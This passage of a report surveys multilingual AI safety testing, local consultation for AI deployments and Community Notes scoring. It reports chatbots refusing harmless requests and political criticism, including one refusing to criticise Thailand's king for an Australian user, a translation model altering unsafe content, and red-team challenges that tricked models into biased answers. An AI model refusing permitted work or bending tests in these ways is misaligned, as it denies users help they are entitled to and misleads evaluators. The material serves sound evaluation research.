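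Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance to compare each of the 87 identities in RupeeBias with everyone else, about four would by chance appear to be treated differently, even if the system were perfectly fair. The company would have to repeat the test for those groups before drawing conclusions.

No company can test for every community, but one operating in India should still test for caste and religion, which affect hundreds of millions of people there. It can start with the groups that a mistake would harm most, and add smaller ones when local people or complaints point to a problem. For a system that gives salary advice nationwide, the first tests should probably cover caste, religion, sex and region. For one that allocates fishing permits in Goa, they would need to cover seafarers and fishermen.

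## Are chatbots tested for harm in the languages people use them in?

A chatbot will usually try to answer in whatever language a user writes, even if its developer hasn't tested it in that language. As a Singaporean official pointed out in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, many safety tests use English questions, while companies increasingly offer chatbots in Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages. The caste-bias tests in India looked for one kind of unfair treatment, but developers also need to know whether a chatbot helps with crimes, reveals private information or refuses requests it should fulfil.

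### How developers test a chatbot

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers send to every model they want to compare. Some questions ask for something harmful, such as help with money laundering, and others only look harmful. In red teaming, experts write their own questions and follow up on the answers, so they can find problems the benchmark doesn't cover.

Asking two models 700 questions in each of ten languages produces 14,000 answers, so testers often use another language model to grade them and ask people to check the grades.

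Safety training and testing can favor English at every step. Mustafa and Wu (2026) explain in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that developers teach models what to refuse mainly with English examples. Researchers often write benchmark questions in English and then translate them. Red-team experts may know a lot about AI but little about the country where the chatbot is used. The grader may also be weak in the language being tested. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe a test in nine languages in which one of the two graders officially supported only English.

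### Which languages and harms are missing?

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. They searched the main conferences on language technology and AI, preprint servers, and government and industry reports for work on safety or on languages other than English. They also added two English-only benchmarks that other researchers often copy. Twenty-seven of the benchmarks measure harm. The other ten measure ability, such as answering factual questions in African languages, and served as a comparison.

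The researchers gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on nine dimensions. The table shows the averages for the 27 safety benchmarks.

| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Results by language | Full figures for each language, with analysis | 1.44 |
| Scarce data | A method for dealing with the shortage | 1.33 |
| Native data | Text that mostly comes from native speakers | 1.07 |
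| Cultural adaptation | A design for the local culture from the start | 0.96 |
| Wrongful refusals | A measure of how often models refuse harmless requests | 0.93 |
| Local harms | Categories of harm that come from the place itself | 0.81 |
| Community role | Local people taking part throughout | 0.78 |
| Practical use | Use in a live product | 0.78 |
| Dialects and code-mixing | Systematic testing of both | 0.44 |

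Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero for dialects and code-mixing, so they tested only the standard written form of a language. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa were largely absent. Seven of the 27 focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to write tests in low-resource languages, but they have more often used that knowledge to measure models' abilities than to test for harm.

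The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. Mustafa did the original scoring, and when Wu independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time but were within one point of each other 92% of the time. They then tightened the definitions they had disagreed on most, including the one for dialects. Their search also favoured work published in English, so they may have missed tests published only in languages such as Portuguese or Arabic.

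### Why a translated test misses local harms

Like translated tests of hate-speech detectors, translated chatbot tests cover only the harms included in the English version. IndoSafety, one of the benchmarks in the review, identifies seven kinds of harm specific to Indonesia. These include harms connected with regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of the seven appears in the two widely used lists of harms that Mustafa and Wu compared them with.

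Replacing a few local details does not solve this. CultureGuard, a large set of safety examples, replaced the American social security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the Western list of harms. Translation tools can also interfere with a test. When researchers used ChatGPT to translate a benchmark between Chinese and English, it refused some of the unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers.

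Some translated questions stop making sense in their new setting. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cantonese test about intellectual property that included T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that graded the answers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the question no longer tested for copyright violations. Questions that don't come from English can have the same problem. Testers using a set of privacy questions from Japan asked models, in Telugu, about the family of a man in Yokohama.

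FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark, covers Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence as well as standard safety topics. ChatGPT gave unacceptable answers to 53% of its questions, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. The FLAMES questions were also deliberately harder, so local content probably explains only part of the difference. Even so, a developer who had used only the other benchmarks would have thought the model rarely gave unacceptable answers in Chinese.

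Translated tests are still useful because asking the same questions in every language makes the answers easier to compare. If Indonesian and English speakers each wrote their own test, a lower score in Indonesian might only mean that the Indonesian questions were harder. Developers therefore need translated questions to compare languages and locally written ones to find local harms.

Locally written tests have gaps too. AraSafe contains 12,000 questions from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. AraSafe still shows that local speakers can write such tests, and 30 Bengali speakers also wrote 3,000 questions about everyday ethics, including how to behave during power cuts.

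A large developer should be able to afford to do the same. One benchmark project paid professionals $19–54 an hour to adapt text into 28 languages. At those rates, 1,000 questions would cost roughly $3,200–9,000 per language before grading, assuming each takes ten minutes. A shortage of data is not much of an obstacle either, since testing a model takes far less text than training one. The main thing developers lack is knowledge of what to ask, which local people can supply.

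### Singapore's test with local experts

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The experts used English and their own languages to test Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

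Before the tests, the experts chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own country. IMDA started the discussion with BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark designed for the United States. BBQ has no category for bias based on which region of a country someone comes from, but experts from five of the nine countries put this bias among their top three. The Indian experts added caste. BBQ covers age, but Western tests usually look for prejudice against old people, and the Vietnamese experts were worried about prejudice against the young.

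The organisers asked the experts to behave like ordinary users. One tester asked the model to name three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and write a dialogue between them. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. These choices matched local stereotypes about each group's vices, which a reader who didn't know Singapore might have missed.

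The experts submitted 2,209 answers that they considered biased. Graders accepted 1,335 of these, including 67% of the regional-language submissions and 49% of the English ones. IMDA treats this as a sign that the models' protections against bias were weaker in the regional languages, but the comparison is flawed. The percentages are shares of the answers that experts chose to submit, not of all answers. The questions also differed between languages, and many of the experts were probably more inventive in their own language. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while a speaker from each country graded the rest. The challenge is therefore much better evidence of which biases exist than of how common they are in each language.

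### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI, and these institutes cooperate through a network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network began with a pilot that measured a model's ability in 14 languages but not its safety. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, according to Korea AISI, the South Korean institute.

The second test, which Vij and colleagues describe, did cover safety. The institutes translated up to 699 questions into each of nine languages and gave them to two 2024 models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The questions were about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

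On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results in the other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results. On privacy, the English results were worse than those in the best-scoring other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. These results come from a single run with few human graders per language, so small differences between languages may not be real.

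Vij and colleagues also compared the human judgements with those of a third language model. The model disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. A developer who relied on the model's judgements alone could therefore report a false gap or miss a real one.

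In the third test, the institutes gave models tools and tasks to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks. The institutes adapted the rest from existing benchmarks and translated them from English.

IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, this time to test whether applications built on language models leak confidential data. The table compares it with the earlier safety tests.

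| Test | Languages besides English | Models | Who wrote the questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2024 | Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese | Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23, SEA-LION | Experts from nine countries |
| Second joint test | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Authors of existing benchmarks |
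| Third joint test | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Two unnamed models | Mostly authors of existing benchmarks, with ten tasks from Kenya |
| Singapore, 2026 | Burmese, Chinese, Filipino, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Lao, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese | SEA-LION v4, Gemma 3 | Experts from 14 countries |

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards can be weaker outside English. So does *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. African researchers and volunteers have also begun to build tests. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), a public contest held that spring, attracted 320 participants, and the organisers turned their submissions into a benchmark.

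It can be hard to find out which languages a developer supports, let alone which it has tested for harm. When IMDA prepared its 2024 challenge, it found that Llama's developer ruled out support for Korean, Aya's listed many languages, and Claude's made no claims about proficiency in any. In the third joint test, the developer of one model described it as multilingual without naming the languages. A hospital in Kenya can't tell from such a description whether anyone has checked the model's answers in Swahili. Developers could solve this in the system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. For each language, they could list the number of test questions, who wrote them, who graded the answers, and the rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals.

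### When a chatbot refuses too much

Most safety tests count harmful answers, but a chatbot can also fail people by refusing reasonable requests. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measured these refusals systematically. In one of them, Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but more likely to refuse harmless requests. In another, a filter for suspicious text blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali because it treated unfamiliar wording as a sign of danger.

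Chatbots may wrongly refuse to help with political criticism. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers sent requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study.

The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws that punish some criticism of the authorities, and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. The researchers repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or avoided the task, for instance by writing a protest flyer that criticised nobody.

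| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or depict it in satire | 94% | 92% |

Models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise the authorities in restrictive places as in other places. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) puts the refusal rate for China at 45%. The models differed widely, and some refused about equally often for restrictive and other places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case saying it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump.

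National speech laws do not fully explain the refusal rates. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest rate of the ten places. Models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims it, though the study did not test this. Each group also had only five places, which differ in many ways besides their speech laws.

### How one country's speech limits reach users elsewhere

All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to criticise the king of Thailand. When asked for a flyer criticising him, Gemini 3 Pro still replied that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The Oversight Board could not establish why models do this but suggests several possible causes.

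One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Where criticising the king is illegal, people publish less criticism, and much of what appears online about it may concern arrests and trials. A model could learn to associate such criticism with danger. Developers also train models to avoid causing harm, which may lead a model to refuse to write a flyer that could get someone arrested, even if the user is in Brisbane. A developer might also restrict criticism deliberately, to satisfy a government or reduce its own legal risk.

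A refusal that a model learns in training can affect users everywhere, whereas a social network can hide a post in Thailand and leave it visible in Australia. Many companies build products on the same model, so those products may refuse the same requests without the companies or their customers knowing why. Models' own explanations are little help because they don't reliably identify what caused a refusal.

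Concern for users' safety is sometimes a reasonable motive. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. Someone in Bangkok might well want to know that a flyer could lead to prison. But a model can give that warning and still write the flyer, which leaves the decision to the user.

The Oversight Board wants developers to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Its study used only English and tested the underlying models, not the chatbots that people use, so it does not show whether a Thai speaker in Bangkok would be refused more often than an English speaker in Brisbane. Researchers could find out by sending chatbots the same requests in both languages from both cities, which would separate the effect of language from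 the effect of location.

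## What does consultation find, and when does it fail?

A company has to watch people use a model or ask them about it to learn what will happen when a nurse, a teacher or a farmer starts using it at work. Test questions can't show this. Google watched users and asked them about its system during a trial in Thailand that began in 2018.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The trial concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's program detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the lab and could in principle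 give a result in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months to study how nurses used the program (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Google had trained the program on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images.

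Patients whose photos the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected photos. The program ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also held up the queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

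The nurses already had a way of sorting patients. Most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise an abnormal eye but not judge how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches, and some sent worrying ones by instant message for a quicker answer. Under the new referral rule, a patient whose eye looked healthy to the nurse still had to travel if the program rejected the photo. Doctors had often dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), and some nurses hoped the program would prove them right.

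Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if Google had involved them earlier. This is convincing for the referrals, because anyone who worked in the clinics could have explained how hard it was for patients to travel. It is less convincing for the rejected images, because the nurses knew their rooms were badly lit but only Google knew how good an image had to be. Google could have estimated the rejection rate by running some of the clinics' old photos through the program before the trial. Okolo also notes that the researchers did fieldwork before the program arrived, so some consultation took place and did not prevent the problem.

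Google changed the referral rule during the study. Eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records and referred only the patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope with imperfect images. Faster internet and better-lit rooms would have cost money, but to change the referral rule, Google mainly needed to know that it was causing harm.

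*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial's results. Among 7,651 patients at nine clinics, the program's recall for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images. These figures don't show what the new referral rule achieved, because screening began before Google changed the rule, and the only referral total, 31.5% of patients, combines referrals for rejected images with those for eye disease and poor vision.

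Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India. The company reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, and its partners aim to provide 6 million more over ten years at no cost to patients.

### What local experts changed in eight systems

In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI systems in use in education, health care, farming and law. The systems operated in 18 languages in Bangladesh, Colombia, Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each had between a few hundred and about 350,000 users. The researchers interviewed ten AI developers and seven "domain experts" for 60 to 90 minutes each. The domain experts worked closely with users and field staff and told the developers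 what those groups needed.

The table shows problems that came up in six of the systems. ReadAI is a pseudonym.

| System | Problem | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| VetBot, livestock advice | Farmers used dialect words for "fever" that it did not recognise | Added the words, then asked farmers to use standard Tamil |
| FarmerChat, farming advice | Models handled Bhojpuri much worse than Hindi | Wrote a glossary that converts Bhojpuri words to Hindi |
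| ASHABot, answers for health workers | It knew nothing about a new benefit for families with a baby girl | Added the policy to its documents |
| Shiksha Copilot, lesson plans | Teachers would not use plans that did not follow their state's official format | Adopted each state's format |
| PROMPTS, text messages for mothers | Standard classifiers misread messages that mixed languages | Had people label about 100,000 messages and trained a new classifier |
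| ReadAI, children's reading tests | A model trained on quiet recordings did badly in noisy places | Collected the recordings again |

Several of these problems emerged only after people started using the systems, even though local experts were working with the developers. ReadAI's team recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones because it wanted high-quality data, although anyone who knew the places where children took the tests could have said they were noisy. People may not mention what seems obvious to them, particularly if they don't know it matters to the software. Developers also make assumptions they never think to check. ASHABot's team assumed that health workers would need no training because they already used WhatsApp, but later found that many needed it. Dennison and colleagues therefore recommend small launches to expose such problems before many people depend on a system.

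VetBot and FarmerChat had similar problems with dialects, and in both cases local people explained them. FarmerChat had the resources to build a glossary, but VetBot lacked the money to put this local knowledge to use. Its developers added the missing words to the model's instructions until there were too many to manage, and then left farmers to adapt to the system.

The researchers asked the domain experts how they handled conflicts between stakeholders' values, but report no open clash between local norms and developers' values. The closest examples involve government rules. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh wants farmers to avoid chemicals, so FarmerChat uses only the state's documents to answer questions from there. A farmer who wants to use pesticide may get little help. ASHABot rejects questions about the sex of an unborn baby because Indian law bans revealing it, a rule meant to prevent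 the abortion of girls. The law overrides what some families want, but few developers would object to it.

The teams may have missed other conflicts. They did not look for cultural, caste or identity-based bias because they lacked the time and resources, so some users may have received worse answers without anyone finding out.

These interviews are good evidence of how problems came to light and what it took to fix them, but weaker evidence that the systems served people well, because the researchers did not interview the farmers, patients and mothers who used them. Non-profit organisations ran all eight systems and let people use them for free, and such organisations may listen to local experts more readily than a company that needs to make money. Two of the four researchers had helped to build three of the systems, although neither was interviewed.

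### Giving local people a regular role

Advisers need time as well as knowledge. CataractBot answers questions from patients before and after eye surgery, and a doctor reviews every message before the patient sees it. The doctors had already been answering patients on WhatsApp, so the system fitted into their existing work. ASHABot sent health workers' questions that it could not answer to local experts, who had other responsibilities and often replied too late. By then the health worker had looked elsewhere or left the patient without guidance. Cataract patients could also wait longer for an answer than health workers could, so staffing explains only part of the difference between the two systems.

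PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. To save staff time for the questions that most need it, a classifier sends urgent and medical questions to a staffed help desk. The AI answers about 80% of the total, which still leaves roughly 2,400 a day for staff.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian online platform, gives local people a permanent role in content moderation by assigning moderators to posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues found that users were largely satisfied with this. On large platforms, by contrast, moderators from one country often review posts from a whole region.

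It isn't clear whether a much larger platform could copy JamiiForums. One difficulty would be sudden increases in work, such as the tenfold rise in cases that BSR described during the fighting in Gaza in 2021. A company that allows moderators to review only their own language can't reassign moderators from other languages to help, so it would need spare staff in each language or people it could call on at short notice.

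Native speakers also build datasets, as they did for AfriHate. In the regions that Elswah and colleagues studied, researchers had worked with their communities to collect examples of particular dialects and asked students and friends to label them. Many of these researchers felt that technology companies did not listen to them or use their expertise. A company that wants advice on these languages could start by contacting researchers who have published work on them.

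### Meta's Trusted Partner channel

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected civil society groups a separate channel for reporting dangerous posts. Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023) describes the programme as a way to work more closely with local organisations and strengthen their ability to monitor social media. The channel could in principle solve the problem activists in Myanmar had when their warnings reached Facebook employees who could not act on them.

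In practice, Meta's Trusted Partner programme had many of the faults of ordinary reporting. Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit* summarises the findings of *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review by the media non-profit Internews. The programme's 465 member groups reported content such as death threats and incitement to violence, but Meta responded slowly and inconsistently, and sometimes not at all. Some groups waited as long as ordinary users do. According to PetaPixel's *Meta’s Trusted Partner Program is Failing Miserably* (2023), Rafiq Copeland, who wrote the review, concluded that Meta advertised an emergency channel without providing the resources for one.

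In December 2023, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responded to partners, particularly where its own tools for finding harmful posts were limited. In *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, Meta commits to sharing information on both. An average response time would not be enough, because it would leave out reports that never got a response. Meta would also need to give the share of reports it answered in each country and the number that led to action.

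Trusted Partners bring Meta local knowledge that its reviewers often lack, so the programme's failures are mostly due to staffing and priorities. Recruiting more partners would make these failures worse unless Meta also hired more people to read the reports.

### From being informed to holding a veto

Participation can mean anything from reading an announcement to being able to stop a launch. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described the range of participation in American cities as a "ladder" from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. A ladder with fewer levels is enough for AI systems.

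| Degree | What participants can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn what the company has decided | Facebook users in Myanmar, who received a Burmese translation of its rules |
| Heard | Give advice or report problems | Meta's Trusted Partners |
| Sharing decisions | Change part of the product themselves | Teachers who edit Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans |
| Holding a veto | Stop an answer or a launch | Doctors who review CataractBot's messages |

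Some local institutions could veto a whole deployment. For example, PROMPTS began work in a county only after the county government signed a formal agreement. But the people with vetoes in these systems were doctors, judges and officials, and Dennison and colleagues describe no veto for patients, mothers or farmers. Farmers who dislike FarmerChat can stop using it, but people threatened on a social network can't protect themselves by leaving it.

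More participation is not always better. If a doctor had to approve every PROMPTS message, many women would wait longer for answers to simple questions. The case for a veto is strongest when a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse, and when the people holding the veto would suffer the consequences or have a duty to those who would.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). A company does this when it cites people's involvement to make a system look fair or legitimate, although those people had little influence over it. Sloane and colleagues also argued that machine learning already depends on a great deal of unrecognised participation, including data labelling. Involving more people can therefore increase exploitation if they get neither pay nor power in return.

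A company accused of participation-washing could respond by showing what it changed because of the advice and what participants had the power to stop. Google's work in Thailand does fairly well on the first test because the team changed the referral rule after watching the clinics. The Trusted Partner programme does badly if Meta cites it as evidence of local knowledge while leaving partners' reports unanswered. Unanswered reports do not prove that Meta created the programme for show, since an understaffed programme could also fail to reply.

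### Is consultation too slow or too expensive?

A long consultation can harm people if it delays a useful product. When commercial models were still poor in some African languages, the PROMPTS team trained its own. One developer said that waiting a year for better models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

A company doesn't have to finish consulting before anyone uses the product. When PROMPTS added Hausa, a help-desk expert reviewed the model's answers until the developers trusted them. Women could use the service in the meantime, and the reviewer could catch mistakes before they did any harm. Skipping early advice can also cause delays. ReadAI, which gathered about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, had to redo its data collection because the first recordings were too quiet.

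The need for repeated review is a more serious problem. Teachers had to review about 800 Shiksha Copilot lesson plans for each of six grades in every state, or 4,800 plans per state. At 15 minutes per plan, that would take 1,200 hours per state, and they have to repeat it whenever the curriculum changes. One domain expert said this work threatened the project's long-term survival. A small non-profit may have to cover fewer states, but for a company such as Google or Meta, 1,200 hours is less than one employee's working year.

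Better models will reduce some of these costs. Commercial models eventually outperformed the PROMPTS team's own Swahili model, so part of that investment was useful only briefly. But local knowledge of which questions are urgent, or which words mothers use for a symptom, remains useful when the team replaces the model.

### Whom should a company ask?

People who speak for a community may know only part of it. FarmerChat's team found that women often used everyday words for farm machinery, while men used more technical ones. A company that asked only men would have built a system that understood women less well. An earlier version of the study, *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), reports that limited resources often pushed teams towards widely spoken languages and dominant groups, even when developers wanted to reach others.

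How many people a company needs to consult depends on the question. A single Arabic speaker could have told Meta that Al-Aqsa is a mosque, and anyone could have checked. Deciding which insults a platform should remove takes many more people, including those whom the insults target. ReadAI systematically chose whose voices to record. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, it picked ten districts that together covered as much linguistic diversity as possible. A company could choose people to consult in a similar way, instead of relying on whoever already has a contact at headquarters.

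Governments may use consultation to control what people can say or learn. Elswah and colleagues point out that uniform worldwide rules help platforms resist outside interference, including from governments. TikTok, by contrast, adapts some of its rules to each region, which can make it harder for users to challenge local norms that violate their rights. In Myanmar, the authorities were persecuting the Rohingya, so a company that consulted only the authorities about the Rohingya would have been taking advice from their persecutors.

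Some services need government support, so refusing to deal with governments is not a general solution. PROMPTS operates under each county government's name, which helps mothers trust it. When FarmerChat advertised on Facebook, many farmers assumed that a free service must be a scam. A reasonable compromise is to take officials' advice on matters like medical procedures or lesson formats, and to consult independent groups separately wherever the government could be a source of harm.

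Asking the majority what is acceptable can also build its prejudices into a product, as with a matchmaking service that treats marriage between castes as a mistake. Nobody examined caste bias in the eight systems despite extensive local involvement, which suggests that local experts may not raise such prejudices unless asked. A company therefore has to seek out the people most likely to suffer discrimination, and it should talk to them separately because they may not speak freely in front of employers or neighbours.

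### What do participants risk?

Consultation can become a way to get free work. At ReadAI, 2,900 volunteers spent a total of 475 hours labelling 33,000 recordings, or about ten minutes per volunteer. That is a small favour to a non-profit whose service is free. Unpaid work is harder to justify when a profitable company asks experts for it, as a Quechua linguist said Google had done. Unpaid consultation also favours people who can afford to work without pay, which makes the advice less representative.

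Paying participants solves most of this problem but can make them reluctant to criticise the company. The company can reduce this risk by giving local advisers the kind of independence BSR had when it assessed Facebook in Myanmar. The advisers' agreement would guarantee their fee whatever they say and allow them to publish their advice.

Participants can risk much more than their time. Someone who advises a foreign company on hate speech by an army or a ruling party could face death threats, as did a human rights defender in Myanmar who was accused of helping UN investigators.

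A company can protect participants by keeping their names secret, as Meta usually does when it revises its rules. But this makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whom the company consulted, which makes participation-washing easier. The company could publish the advice and its response without names, and let an independent organisation check who took part. If any contact with the company would put local people in danger, the company can ask exiles and researchers abroad, although they may miss recent changes in slang or local politics.

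### Does consultation make deployments safer?

None of the studies of Facebook, the Thai clinics or the eight systems compares similar deployments with and without consultation, so they can't show how much harm consultation prevents on average, or whether spending the same money on reviewers or data would prevent more.

These studies do give a clear view of individual cases. Domain experts read ASHABot's logs, saw that it could not answer questions about the new benefit for baby girls, and added the missing policy so that it could. It is hard to think of another explanation for that improvement. Such cases show that local people can find errors that developers have missed, but not how many errors everyone missed or how often the advice was wrong.

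Comparing organisations that consult with those that don't would not isolate the effect of consultation either, because they usually differ in other ways. PROMPTS reached far more people than VetBot, but it also had government agreements and a staffed help desk, while VetBot relied on volunteers.

A randomised trial would separate these effects. For example, a company about to introduce a screening program in 60 clinics could consult staff and patients in 30 of them, chosen at random, and spend the same amount on extra technical testing for the other 30. It would then count rejected images, unnecessary referrals and missed cases of disease in both groups. The 11 clinics in Thailand would have been too few, because differences between clinics in lighting, internet speed and patient numbers could easily hide the effect.

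The hardest part would be keeping the groups separate. If nurses in the first group reported that patients could not travel to referrals, the company would want to change the rule everywhere, but doing so would make the comparison underestimate what consultation had achieved. The company could delay minor improvements in the second group until the trial ended, but it would have to agree beforehand to fix anything dangerous in all 60 clinics at once.

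## When should a product be held back from a country?

If local people warn a company of a danger that it can't remove before the planned launch, the company has to decide whether to launch anyway, delay or stay out of the country. Meta faces this choice with Community Notes, a feature in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Meta introduced the feature in the United States in 2025, ended its work with independent fact-checkers there, and wants to expand the feature to other countries.

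### How a note gets published

If a simple majority could publish a note, the larger political camp would control what appeared. Community Notes instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Meta built its version from the public code of X, formerly Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out the scoring rule in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name:

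predicted rating = constant + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The constant reflects how readily contributors overall rate notes as helpful, and the rater's term is higher for people who rate more generously than average. The program assigns positions on a single line using only past ratings, placing people who rate alike close together. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's own term is the helpfulness that generosity and position don't explain. X publishes a note if this term is high enough, subject to some further checks.

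Suppose the constant is 0.5, every rater's term is 0, and a note needs a term of at least 0.3 (an invented cut-off). Fifty supporters of Party A are at +1 on the line and 50 supporters of Party B are at −1. If only Party A's supporters like a note, a note position of 0.5 explains every rating:

- Party A: 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1
- Party B: 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The note's own term is 0, so it stays hidden. A scam warning that 45 people in each party find helpful has a position of 0. Its average rating is 0.9, which gives it a term of 0.4, so it appears under the post.

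### When a country divides along a second line

Suppose this country also has an ethnic minority, and someone writes a note falsely claiming that the minority spreads a disease. Ten of the 100 raters, five in each party, belong to the minority and reject the note. The other 90 rate it as helpful.

| Note | Helpful, Party A | Helpful, Party B | Note's term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Party B | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 | Hidden |
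| Scam warning | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.4 | Published |
| False claim, 10 minority raters | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.4 | Published |
| False claim, 40 minority raters | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.1 | Hidden |

The scam warning and the false claim get the same score, even though the ten people who disliked the scam warning may have nothing in common and the ten who rejected the false claim include every one of the minority's raters. A line that only separates the parties can't capture this difference. A true note defending the minority would fail if only those ten raters found it helpful. The risk is greatest for groups that are small or have few contributors.

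If the program had a second line that placed the majority at +1 and the minority at −1, it could attribute the ratings of the false claim to raters' positions on that line, and the note's own term would fall to 0. But it would need enough ratings from the minority to find that line. The line it finds may not be political. A technical expert consulted for the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) explained that if contributors disagree mostly about a football star, the line will reflect that division.

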